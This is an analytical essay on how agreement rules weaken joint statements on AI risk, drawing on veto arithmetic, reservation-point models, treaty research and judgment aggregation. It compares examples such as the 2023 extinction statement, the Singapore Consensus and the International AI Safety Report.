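# How consensus drafting dilutes and shapes joint scientific statements on AI risk

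## How joint texts on AI risk are written, and what dilution means

A joint text on AI risk is a document about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence that many researchers issue under their own names. These texts range from a single sentence to well over a hundred pages. Since 2023 they have carried the names of the heads of competing AI companies, winners of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computing) and professors in China, North America and Europe. New ones are still appearing. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report of 29 September, senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft put their names to a policy paper that month. Two weeks later about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to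 enforce safety standards* (2026).

Agreement between rivals gives a joint text weight. But if any participant can strike out what they dislike, the text may shrink towards its lowest common denominator, the claims that no participant rejects. Dilution is the loss of strength or detail caused by this need for agreement rather than by the evidence. The main difficulty in identifying dilution is that a sentence can also get weaker because the stronger version was wrong.

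The usual worry is that a joint text gains breadth by giving up specificity. Breadth is how many people endorse the text and how much they differ in employer, country and opinion. Specificity is the extent to which the text names an actor, an action, a quantity, a date or a condition that someone could later check.

### Five kinds of joint text

The convener is the person or organisation that starts a joint text, invites the participants and usually writes the draft. The kinds of text differ mainly in what the convener lets other people do to the draft.

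Signatories of a joint statement can sometimes do little except sign it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a 22-word sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that a few prominent experts saw it first, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then went to the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

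A workshop statement comes from a small group that meets in person and agrees on a text. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, convened one of these meetings with three colleagues at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the statement in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories.

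A policy paper with many authors argues a case at length, with references. It often goes through a journal, whose editors and referees can ask for changes without endorsing the result. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) has 25 authors, who call it a "short consensus paper". *Science* published it in May 2024.

Research agendas list the problems that researchers think most need work, and their conveners may revise them through several rounds of comments. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries. Attendees then gave feedback in writing and in person. The text was published on 8 May, according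 to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which also calls the text a living document. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the process for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, starting from the 2025 text.

An assessment report is a long joint text that summarises the evidence for governments and usually makes no policy recommendations. Bengio chaired the team of more than 30 people that wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations provided comments.

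| Kind | Example | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence circulated for signature | Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety |
| Workshop statement | International Dialogue on AI Safety, Ditchley Park | 31 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Policy paper with many authors | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | 20 May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues |
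| Research agenda revised through comments | First *Singapore Consensus* | 8 May 2025 | Song and colleagues |
| Assessment report with a chair | Second *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues |

The groups overlap heavily. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had a part in all five documents. This helps in studying the effect of method, because the same people were involved in texts produced by quite different procedures. It also means that the five documents amount to much less than five independent opinions.

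### The drafting cycle, and where passages go missing

The full drafting process starts with the convener's draft, followed by circulation, written comments, a meeting, a redraft and a final call for signatures. Few texts go through every step. A one-sentence statement can be circulated without a meeting, and an assessment report may list its contributors without asking them to sign.

What a convener leaves out from the start is the hardest loss to see, because no draft ever contained it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that his organisation had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quotes him as saying of longer statements that "people might object to small details." Hendrycks was drafting to avoid objections that nobody had yet made. Decisions about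 scope also exclude material from the start, and they exclude more of it at once. The *Singapore Consensus* does not cover policy research. The second *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the first edition covered. Bengio's foreword attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" and a wish to complement other bodies' work.

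Once a draft circulates, participants can ask in writing for cuts, and whoever is drafting the text decides whether to make them. For the *International AI Safety Report*, outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Bengio and colleagues incorporated comments "where appropriate". Someone who joins at the later stage may never learn what an earlier reader persuaded the writers to drop.

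Meetings leave less of a record. Participants can drop a paragraph because someone objects aloud or because time runs out. Many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, co-hosted one in Singapore in December 2024 and published a summary of "some common views" without attributing any of them to a speaker.

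During the redraft, a single participant may be able to veto a passage, or keep it out, either under a formal rule or by credibly threatening not to sign. Conveners can also exclude contested proposals through the aim they set. Song and colleagues set out to record "points of broad consensus", so a proposal that half the participants liked had no claim to a place. Instead of simply keeping or cutting a disputed passage, some procedures allow a dissent note, which is a footnote or appendix that records a participant's disagreement with the agreed text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the rulebook for the first assessment report, provides for one.

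The wording is normally fixed by the final call for names, so at that stage the text loses potential signatories rather than content. If the convener badly wants a particular name, though, a refusal can still reopen the draft. Hendrycks's remarks show that the prospect of such a refusal also affects the drafting from the start.

### What a name on the text means

A signatory endorses a finished text by name. A contributor helped to write or review it but may not endorse all of it. An adviser comments on drafts but doesn't decide what goes in the text. Newspapers often don't distinguish between these roles, and a list of a hundred "experts behind" a document may include very few people who would defend every line.

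Endorsement disclaimers, which state that the people named do not necessarily agree with every point, serve different purposes in different texts. The one in the first *Singapore Consensus* separates contributors from their employers by stating that they took part "in their individual capacities". The disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report* is much broader. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, the supporting governments, or even the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Its advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". An adviser's tie to the text can be loose. For example, the first edition lists Ciarán Seoighe as the expert for Ireland. In Silicon Republic's article on that edition, *‘The stakes are high’*, he described his role as connecting the report with Ireland's AI specialists.

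Signing is a stronger act, but it still doesn't imply full agreement. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A day after publication, it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The website let people attach comments, and some showed little enthusiasm. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Most signatories gave no reasons. Of the 1,134 listed in a copy that a GitHub user saved on 28 July, 70 left a comment and 267 withheld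 their names from the public (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

A person's reservation point is the strongest version of a claim or demand they will sign, and it differs from person to person. For Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, it lay between two texts from 2023. He criticised the March open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, saying that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the one-sentence statement, which asked for no pause.

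This limit depends on a person's circumstances as well as their convictions. Hinton said that he left Google so that he could speak more freely. InfoCom reports that the company employees who co-wrote the September 2026 policy paper did so in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on it. A government's nominee may be free to agree that a risk is growing but not that his own government should legislate. The effect on a person's reputation also matters, and it depends on who else has signed. Hendrycks called the 2023 sentence a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, which suggests that having other signatories can raise a person's reservation point.

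The idea does not explain every absence. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter but were not among the first signatories of the milder sentence. They may have found it too weak or too vague, or may not have got round to signing it.

### Five things that agreement can do to a sentence

A hypothetical draft might include the sentence "By the end of 2027, governments should require every developer of the most capable models to admit outside auditors during training." If some participants dislike this demand, the simplest remedy is to delete it.

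Hedging weakens a demand without changing what is demanded, as when a statement says governments "may wish to consider" requiring audits. In a factual claim, hedging changes "will" to "could". Abstraction removes the details. "Developers of advanced AI should accept independent scrutiny" is firm, but it leaves out the date, the auditors and the stage of training, so nobody could later establish whether a company had complied. The two are easy to confuse, but a forecast that AI might help an amateur make a named pathogen by 2028 is hedged and specific, while the claim that AI gravely threatens society is firm and vague.

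An ambiguous sentence has more than one natural reading. If a statement asks for "appropriate external oversight", a company's lawyer can take this to mean a consultant whom the company picks and pays, while a regulator can take it to mean an inspector with legal powers. Drafters use strategic ambiguity when they choose such wording so that people who disagree can each accept it under their own reading.

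Addition leaves the original demand unchanged but surrounds it with others. One participant wants a line on trade secrets, another wants relief for small firms, a third wants a paragraph on the benefits of AI, and the demand for an audit becomes one item among many. Song and colleagues say they tried to include the research topics that participants suggested. That may well have improved the agenda, since people from different fields notice different gaps. But it also left each item with less emphasis, which is what Hendrycks had in mind when he told Roose that a long menu "dilutes the message".

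### Diluted compared with what?

To show that reaching agreement weakened a joint text, an investigator needs a baseline to compare it with, which can be an earlier draft, the participants' private views, or the evidence available at the time. A hedge or vague phrase does not establish dilution on its own, because the sentence may have been vague in the convener's first draft, or it may state all that the participants believed or all that anyone knew.

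Comparing a joint text with an earlier draft, where one survives, shows that the wording changed but seldom shows why. Successive editions are a poor substitute for drafts, because events between editions can also change the text. The first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* covered societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse, under the topic of control, and the 2026 edition gave it a separate section. Bengio and colleagues attributed the change to a rise in incidents. A reader with only the two texts could not tell whether the cause was that rise or lobbying by contributors.

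Evidence of private views comes from participants' own accounts and from surveys that question experts one at a time. Participants can describe their own views directly, but they may misremember or have a side to defend. Surveys avoid the pressure to agree, but the respondents are usually not the signatories. Comments such as Sawyer's fall between these two kinds of evidence. The text he signed was stronger than his own opinion, so the need to agree can lead cautious people to sign stronger statements than they would make alone, as well as leading bold people to sign weaker ones.

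The evidence is the baseline that matters most to readers, but it is also the hardest to apply because someone has to judge what the studies available at the time supported. Climate assessments are easier to check because they go back far enough for researchers to compare old projections with later measurements.

Among the other methods, only an experiment can create its own baseline, by giving the same material to people who must agree and to people who need not. Drafting rules show who could have removed a passage, and close reading shows that a phrase has two meanings, but neither provides a baseline. Theory predicts what a given rule should do to a text, but that prediction still has to be tested.

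The reason for a change also matters, and a single omission can have more than one. Hendrycks kept his statement to one sentence partly to unite experts who disagreed about remedies and partly because readers lose the point of a long text. Only the first reason produces dilution as defined above, since a lone author would also have the second.

Sometimes the draft was too confident. If a reviewer points out that a study of one model cannot support a claim about all models, and the writers change "will" to "may", they have corrected the text, even if the reviewer works for a company that would have liked the change anyway. A softer version can fairly be called diluted if most of the participants would have kept the stronger wording when writing alone, after seeing the same evidence and hearing the same discussion.

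In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that between 2026 and 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This range may reflect real disagreement among experts, even though it covers nearly every possibility and looks like the work of a committee. Serious forecasters did disagree, and the rules for the first edition required the writers to report expert disagreement where it existed. If the evidence of early 2026 could not rule out any of the three outcomes, a bolder forecast would have overstated what was known.

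## What agreement rules do to a text: the theory

### The arithmetic of a veto

A group can lose most of a draft even when its members agree about nearly all of it. Suppose 30 people review a text clause by clause, and each independently accepts any given clause with probability 0.95. If everyone has a veto, a clause survives with probability 0.95^30, or about 0.21, so a draft of 20 clauses would shrink to about four. Each person objects to only about one clause in 20, but the objections are spread across the draft, so most clauses draw at least one.

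A slightly looser rule preserves far more of the draft. If 27 acceptances out of 30 are enough, a clause survives with a probability of about 0.94, and the draft keeps about 19 of its 20 clauses. (The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI used this 90 per cent threshold for their list of principles.) The difference is large because the average clause attracts one or two objectors, which is enough to block it under unanimity but not under a rule that allows three.

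Independence is the least realistic assumption here. Some clauses are more contentious than others. Suppose everyone accepts half of the clauses, and each person accepts each of the remaining clauses with probability 0.90. The average is still 0.95, but just over half of the clauses now survive when anyone can veto, and nearly all of those are the uncontroversial ones. People also share opinions with their colleagues. If the 30 consist of ten company researchers, ten academics and ten government nominees, and each group decides as a bloc, the draft faces three possible vetoes instead of 30. The 90 per cent rule then passes no more clauses than unanimity would, because any bloc that objects casts ten votes against the clause.

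| How 30 people decide | Chance that a clause survives if all must accept | Chance if 27 must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each accepting with probability 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Everyone accepts half the clauses; each person accepts the rest with probability 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| In three blocs of ten, each bloc accepting with probability 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| As a single bloc | 0.95 | 0.95 |

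The calculation also assumes that drafters delete any clause that fails, when they would normally try softer wording first. Suppose each person accepts the softened clause with probability 0.99, and anyone who would accept the original would also accept the softer version. The original wording still survives with probability 0.21, the softer version survives with probability 0.53, and the clause disappears with probability 0.26. With redrafting, most clauses survive, but about seven in ten of those are weaker than in the convener's draft.

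A veto can still make a text more accurate. Suppose a draft has equal numbers of true and false clauses, and participants are only slightly better than chance at telling them apart, so each accepts a true clause with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.90. Under a veto, 21 per cent of the true clauses and 4 per cent of the false ones survive, so about 84 per cent of the finished text is true. Under the 90 per cent rule, 94 per cent of the true clauses and 65 per cent of the false ones survive, so only 59 per cent of the text is true. This advantage depends on people objecting more often to false clauses than to true ones. Someone who objects to any clause that would cost their employer money, whether or not it is true, shortens the text without making it more reliable.

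### The strongest text that everyone will sign

Conveners can also make the same demand at different strengths. Strength can be scored from 0, for a text that anyone would sign, to 1, for a text that only the boldest person imaginable would sign. Each participant has a reservation point, which is the strength of the strongest text they would sign. We assume that these points are spread evenly along the scale. The strongest text that the whole group will sign is therefore at the lowest reservation point in the group.

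The chance that all n people will sign a text of strength s is (1 − s)^n. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected strength of the strongest text they will all sign, 1/(n + 1). The same result follows from treating each person's limit as a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. The n points cut the line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the length of the first piece is the strength of the text. For three people the expected strength is 0.25. For 30 people it is about 0.03, although roughly half of them would have signed a text of strength 0.5 or above.

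The 90 per cent rule helps much less in this model. The convener can ignore the three most cautious people, so the fourth-lowest reservation point sets the limit, and its expected value is 4/31, or about 0.13. The rule helps more in the first model because almost everyone there accepts almost everything and the objections are scattered. Here people differ widely about how far to go, so many cautious people remain after three are dropped.

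Most of the loss comes from the first few participants. Going from one person to five lowers the expected strength from 0.5 to 0.17, while adding a thirty-first person to a group of 30 lowers it by only about 0.001, because the newcomer is unlikely to be the most cautious person there. Who is invited can matter more than how many people are. If the convener invites 30 people whose reservation points all lie in the upper half of the scale, the expected strength is about 0.52. A large group can therefore still agree on a strong text if its members think alike.

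Political scientists reached a similar conclusion about treaties. In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes him as saying that where all significant parties must agree, and where they consider a proposal only on its own merits, they will get no further than "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law, adding that only pivotal parties, whose participation is indispensable, have a veto. This matters for joint texts because an open letter from 500 professors can go ahead without any one of them, but a statement meant to show that rival AI companies agree needs the companies.

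The law also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Underdal assumed that each would go its own way. Hovi and Sprinz point out that many organisations instead keep their existing rules, in which case unanimity protects those rules. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, for example, banning trade in a species or lifting a ban requires two-thirds of the votes, so slightly more than a third can keep a ban in place. In a new statement on AI, a clause that fails to win agreement usually drops out, which favours cautious participants. But when drafters revise an earlier edition and need agreement to change it, a bold participant can insist on keeping a strong sentence that the group would never have adopted in a new statement.

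A group's written rules don't always show how it decides. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules used in practice. So a drafting group may prefer to keep talking even when it could outvote an objector.

### When the convener can do without some signatories

Many conveners don't need everyone to sign. In an open call for signatures, people who find the text too strong stay away. If reservation points (the strongest text each person would sign) are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share 1 − s of those invited will sign a text of strength s. The convener then has to decide how much strength to give up for more names.

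One simple way to score a text is to multiply its strength, s, by the share of people who sign it, 1 − s. The score, s(1 − s), peaks at 0.25, when the strength is one half and half the people sign. The text that all 30 people would sign has a strength of about 0.03 and scores about an eighth as much. A convener who values breadth more could square the share who sign, making the score s(1 − s)². The best strength then falls to one third, and two-thirds of the people sign.

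The convener may value breadth even more. If we model this by raising the share to the power k, the best strength for the convener is 1/(k + 1). When k is 30, that is 1/31, which is also the expected strength of a text that 30 people with vetoes would produce. A weak text therefore doesn't prove that anyone blocked a stronger one. The convener may have wanted a long or varied list of names from the start, as Hendrycks did for the 2023 extinction statement.

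Treating every signature as equal is convenient but often wrong. Suppose a text is worth little without the signature of one company's head, who will sign nothing above 0.2. The convener must then choose between a text at 0.2 with that signature and a text at 0.5 without it, and the number of professors willing to sign at 0.5 may hardly affect the choice.

The formula also doesn't account for people who refuse to sign because a text is too weak. If participants have a minimum acceptable strength as well as a maximum, softening the text gains cautious signatories but loses bold ones. No text can satisfy everyone unless the highest minimum in the group is below the lowest maximum. In a large and divided group it often won't be, and the convener will have to leave someone out, whatever the wording.

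### Broad treaties and deep ones

In international relations, a treaty's depth is the extent of cooperation it requires. The best-known argument that broader membership makes treaties shallower is in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998). *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains their model with 11 countries ranked by how much pollution they want to allow, from least to most. The treaty's members vote on one limit for all of them, and under simple majority voting they get the limit that the middle member prefers. If all 11 countries join, that is the sixth country's preference, but if only the five that want the least pollution join, it is the third country's, which is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that treaties that start with few members tend to become deeper than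 those that start with many.

No country in this example has a veto. Adding reluctant members weakens the treaty because it moves the middle of the group. A joint text on AI risk could therefore become milder as its support broadens, even if the drafters decided everything by majority vote.

Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to do the same thing. Suppose two countries want to clean up a shared lake and a third does not much care. The two keen countries can set strict limits for themselves and give the third a loose limit that is still below its current pollution. All three are better off, and admitting the third country gives the others no reason to pollute more. Excluding it would only lose the reduction it was willing to make. In his formal model, the countries bargain over a separate limit for each. Adding a country never makes the agreement less strict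 for the other countries invited to join, though it may let the country that proposes the deal keep somewhat more of its own pollution.

Gilligan's examples fit his argument reasonably well. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer came into force in 1989 with members responsible for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals, and it did not hold them all to the same level. European monetary union, by contrast, required a single money supply, and governments discussed letting a core group of countries go ahead first. But Gilligan admits that his model relies on unanimity among the invited countries. If any refuses, there is no treaty for the time being, so a country cannot stay out and enjoy the others' cleaner water.

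The reply helps less with joint texts than it might seem to. If each of the 30 people in the earlier model published a separate pledge at their own reservation point, the average strength would be 0.5 instead of 0.03. Companies can do something like this when each promises different safety measures, and a text can place heavier duties on large developers than on small ones. People can also take on different commitments by attaching comments to their signatures or writing a dissent note. But a shared factual claim needs a single wording, so 30 signatories who each endorse a different probability of catastrophe have no agreed estimate.

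Separate commitments also take work. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier compare offering all states the same agreement with tailoring agreements between pairs of states. A single agreement ignores differences in how burdensome compliance is for each state, but tailored agreements require many more negotiations. A convener who wants 400 signatures is very unlikely to negotiate a separate text with each signatory.

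Later research has not settled when treaties trade depth for members. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argue that the world trading system became less effective at promoting trade between its members as it grew, although Gilligan had used its founding as an example of a treaty without a trade-off. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off in a group's initial agreement, where large groups differ more in what they want, but not in follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several dimensions, including specificity, so it is probably misleading to describe a simple exchange of depth for members. The same objection applies to the scale from 0 to 1 used above. A demand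 can lose its date but keep its inspectors, and a single score would not show which of the two the signatories could not accept.

### Claims that depend on each other

The discussion so far has treated each clause separately, but in a scientific text some claims support others, and some cannot be true together. Judgment aggregation is the theory of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on linked claims into a single set.

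Majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, imagine a three-member government that has to decide whether another country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether to accept the principle that action is right if and only if the weapons exist. One member says yes to all three. The other two think there are no weapons, but one rejects the principle and wants to act, while the other accepts the principle and opposes action. By two votes to one on each question, the government concludes that there are no weapons, that action is right only if there are, and that it should act.

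Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* (Bright, Dang and Heesen, 2017) sets out their theorem. No procedure can simultaneously handle every combination of consistent individual views, count everyone equally, apply the same standard to each claim, reach a verdict on every claim and never contradict itself.

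Under a unanimity rule, a joint statement includes only claims that every author accepts, so it may leave some questions unanswered. If each author's views are consistent, the shared claims must be consistent too, because every author holds all of them. The authors will also all accept whatever follows from those claims. But a reader cannot tell whether one author in 30 objected to a missing claim or 15 did.

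A 90 per cent rule leaves fewer gaps, but it no longer guarantees consistency. Suppose ten authors vote on ten claims about nine AI companies. Nine of the claims have the form "this company will not be the first to build superhuman AI", one for each company, and the tenth is that one of the nine will be the first. Nine of the authors each expect a different company to win, so each rejects the claim about that company and accepts the other nine claims. The tenth author expects an outsider to win and rejects only the tenth claim. Every claim passes by nine votes to one, so the authors jointly declare that one of the nine companies will be first and that none of them will be.

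Dietrich and List give the general condition for ruling out contradictions. If n people vote and every claim needs the same number of votes, that number must be greater than n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest set of claims that contradict each other only when all of them are present. For ten authors and ten such claims, this means more than nine votes, so all ten must agree. For 30 authors, a threshold of 27 is safe as long as no contradiction needs ten or more claims. An editor would catch the mistake about the nine companies, but could more easily miss one spread across a report with hundreds of forecasts and caveats.

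Missing conclusions are probably a more common problem than contradictions. Suppose that 27 of 30 authors accept that nobody can reliably detect deception in AI models, and 27 accept that hospitals should not rely on those models if nobody can. If a different three reject each claim, only 24 accept both, and the conclusion that hospitals should not rely on the models may get no more than 24 votes. Under a 90 per cent rule, the text would then include both premises but omit the conclusion. Readers would see the omission as timidity, although everyone voted as they believed.

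Under unanimity, this gap cannot arise if the signatories are consistent, sign according to their beliefs, and get to decide on the conclusion. Such a gap in a unanimous text would suggest that the convener had ruled out recommendations, or that someone, such as a government's nominee, believed the conclusion but was not free to sign it.

Bright and colleagues think that unanimity is too much to require of co-authors. They distinguish what a group believes from what it reports, and recommend that, once discussion is over, a paper should contain the claims that a majority would accept. If those claims would be inconsistent with one another, the group should not publish. Under this rule, an author may disagree with parts of their own paper. The three philosophers say that each claim in theirs has the support of at least two of them. The usual alternative is for dissenting authors to withdraw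 their names. In 2008, nearly a third of the roughly 600 physicists in a collaboration at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, did so over a preprint about unexplained particles. *Judgment Aggregation in Science* (2014), an earlier version of the philosophers' paper, found little evidence on how co-authors normally settle such disagreements.

Groups can avoid contradictions by deciding claims in sequence and letting earlier decisions bind later ones, but then the order can determine the result. If the imaginary government votes on the weapons and the principle first, it must conclude that it should not act. If it votes on action and the principle first, it must conclude that the weapons exist, which two of its three members don't believe. Dietrich and List call the second result more disturbing because a decision about what to do determines a judgment of fact. A meeting on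 AI risk that agreed on its recommendations before its findings could make the same mistake.

### Bluffing and vote trading

The models above assume that people report their views honestly. This is a fair assumption when a group votes once on a fixed list of claims, with a set threshold for each, because Dietrich and List show that nobody who wants the result to match their own judgments can then gain by misreporting them. The assumption is less safe when the text can be redrafted, because an objection can change the wording.

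Suppose a participant prefers a text at 0.3 but would sign one at 0.6 rather than have no text. Their reservation point is 0.6, but they have an incentive to tell the convener it is 0.3. If the convener believes them, the text ends up weaker than unanimity required. Several people bluffing at once can weaken it further or end the negotiation. A threat not to sign is therefore weak evidence of what a person would have refused.

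Bold participants can bluff too. Hovi and Sprinz describe two parties, one bold and one cautious, who would both accept either a strong or a weak programme rather than none. If the strong programme comes up first, the cautious party vetoes it, knowing that the bold party will then settle for the weak one. If the weak programme comes up first, the bold party vetoes it, knowing that the cautious party will then settle for the strong one. Both cases require unanimity and differ only in the order of voting. The chair may therefore have more influence over the strength of the text than the most cautious member.

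A convener can make bluffing pointless by circulating a finished text that people can only sign or decline. Threatening to withhold a signature then will not change the text, unless the convener needs that person's signature.

Vote trading can make a text longer instead of weaker. Underdal's law applies when parties judge each proposal on its own merits, which negotiators often don't do. For example, one participant might want a clause on open-source models and another a clause on autonomous weapons, with each gaining three points from their own clause and losing one from the other's. Either clause would be vetoed on its own, but combining them leaves both participants two points better off, so both clauses pass at full strength. Thirty participants could likewise agree on a text with 30 demands that would each have failed alone, as long as each participant valued their favourite clause more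 than they disliked the other 29 combined.

Governments can also trade concessions outside the text. Hovi and Sprinz recount how the United Kingdom resisted a European directive on large power plants in the 1980s, but gave way after other governments compensated its allies and left it isolated. Conveners of joint texts have less to offer, and the easiest thing for them to give is usually space in the document. But a long list of demands does not prove that anyone traded, since some conveners include whatever participants suggest. Successive drafts would be better evidence, particularly if two objections disappeared at the same time.

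### Predictions that evidence can test

If the reservation-point model is roughly right, differences of opinion among the participants should predict a weak text better than their number does. A dozen people from rival companies and governments might agree only on a general warning, even though a thousand people from similar backgrounds could sign something strong. Under a veto, most signatories should also have been willing to sign something stronger. In the model, a group of 30 produces a text at 0.03, while the average reservation point is 0.5. Surveys of individual experts should show this gap, but researchers would have to ask both whether experts would sign a stronger text and whether they would prefer one, since someone can be willing to sign a stronger text without preferring it.

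Replacing unanimity with a 90 per cent threshold should save many clauses when objections are scattered across the group, but few when they come from a bloc larger than a tenth of it. Strong passages should survive longer when drafters revise an existing text and need agreement to change it than when they write a new one. Texts negotiated in meetings should gain clauses if participants trade votes, while texts circulated for signature should stay short.

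Several of these predictions could fail if members persuade one another. The models all treat opinions as fixed, but people who spend three days discussing the evidence may change their minds, and their reservation points may move up or down and closer together. If groups with a veto regularly produced texts close to what their average member would have written alone, the simple models would be wrong about them. Strategic ambiguity could also make a text look stronger than the lowest reservation point allows, although its signatories would not have agreed to the same thing.

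## Who can block a passage: drafting rules and the recording of dissent

The written rules for joint texts on AI risk almost never give every participant a veto, unlike the simplest models of agreement. Most let a chair or a small drafting team decide what stays in, and they differ mainly in what participants can do if their objections are rejected.

The table compares the procedures for four joint texts with one that three researchers proposed for a United Nations panel in 2025. Only the proposed procedure would have let governments vote on the wording, and the UN did not adopt it.

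| | First *International AI Safety Report* (2024 rules) | UN scientific panel (2026) | Oxford proposal for the UN panel (2025) | First *Singapore Consensus* (2025) | Asilomar principles (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | The chair and the writers he appoints | The 40 members, with three drafting staff | A committee of 15 to 20 experts | A planning committee | The conference organisers |
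| Who may comment | Governments' nominees and senior advisers | Outside experts, if the panel consults them | States, companies and civil society groups | Everyone at the conference | Everyone at the conference |
| Threshold | None, but the chair seeks consensus | "Broad consensus" | Consensus among the experts; two-thirds of a council of states to amend or approve | "Broad consensus" | 90 per cent for each principle |
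| Who settles a deadlock | The chair | The founding resolution names nobody | The states, by a two-thirds vote | The drafters, who aim to leave contested points out | Nobody: the principle drops out |
| How dissent appears | Footnote or appendix | General disclaimer | Footnote by any state | General disclaimer | People decline to sign |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No | Research priorities only | Yes |

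### A chair with the last word

Clause 11 of the UK government's 33-clause rulebook for the first *International AI Safety Report* required the writers to stay neutral on policy and barred them from making recommendations. This kept out the proposals governments were most likely to fight over, such as licensing or a pause, without anyone having to object. A lone author working under the same rule would also have left out these proposals, so their absence is not evidence of how the group behaved. But governments may have wanted the rule because they expected to disagree.

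Clause 17 gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers. About 30 governments and the UN nominated the members of the expert advisory panel, but the panel can only advise him.

Clauses 31 to 33 set out what happens when a nominee objects. The chair and the secretariat first try to find wording that the whole panel can accept. If the panel's meetings don't produce such wording, the chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. An objection can therefore lead to softer wording, a dissent note, or nothing if the objector doesn't want a note, and readers can tell that someone objected only if there is a note.

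The nominees have no veto under these rules, because the chair can always keep a passage and print their dissent in a footnote. The right to a footnote still gives them some leverage. If a large country's nominee dissented from the passage on losing control of AI, newspapers would probably report it, so a chair who wanted a united panel might soften the passage to avoid the dissent.

Only the governments' nominees have this option. Under the rulebook, the writers and senior advisers have nothing similar. Their disagreements can still reach readers through clause 8, which requires a report to explain where and why the wider expert community disagrees. But unlike a dissent note, that explanation doesn't show that someone who worked on the report rejects part of it.

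These procedures covered only the two versions of the first report, and clause 14 called for a review before any later one. Bengio and colleagues describe a somewhat different arrangement for the 2026 edition, in which the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This seems to spread the final say across more than 30 people. The description of the process doesn't mention a separate attempt to bring the nominees to a consensus. Neither the advisory panel nor the report endorses a particular policy. The contents list includes no appendix for differing views, although a footnote could still contain one.

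Because nobody needs to endorse the whole text, people who would struggle to sign the same statement can work on the same report. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who was one of the report's writers, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. The procedure didn't require the three men to agree on a sentence about extinction, which might have been very bland if they had all needed to sign it.

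### Broad consensus without a number

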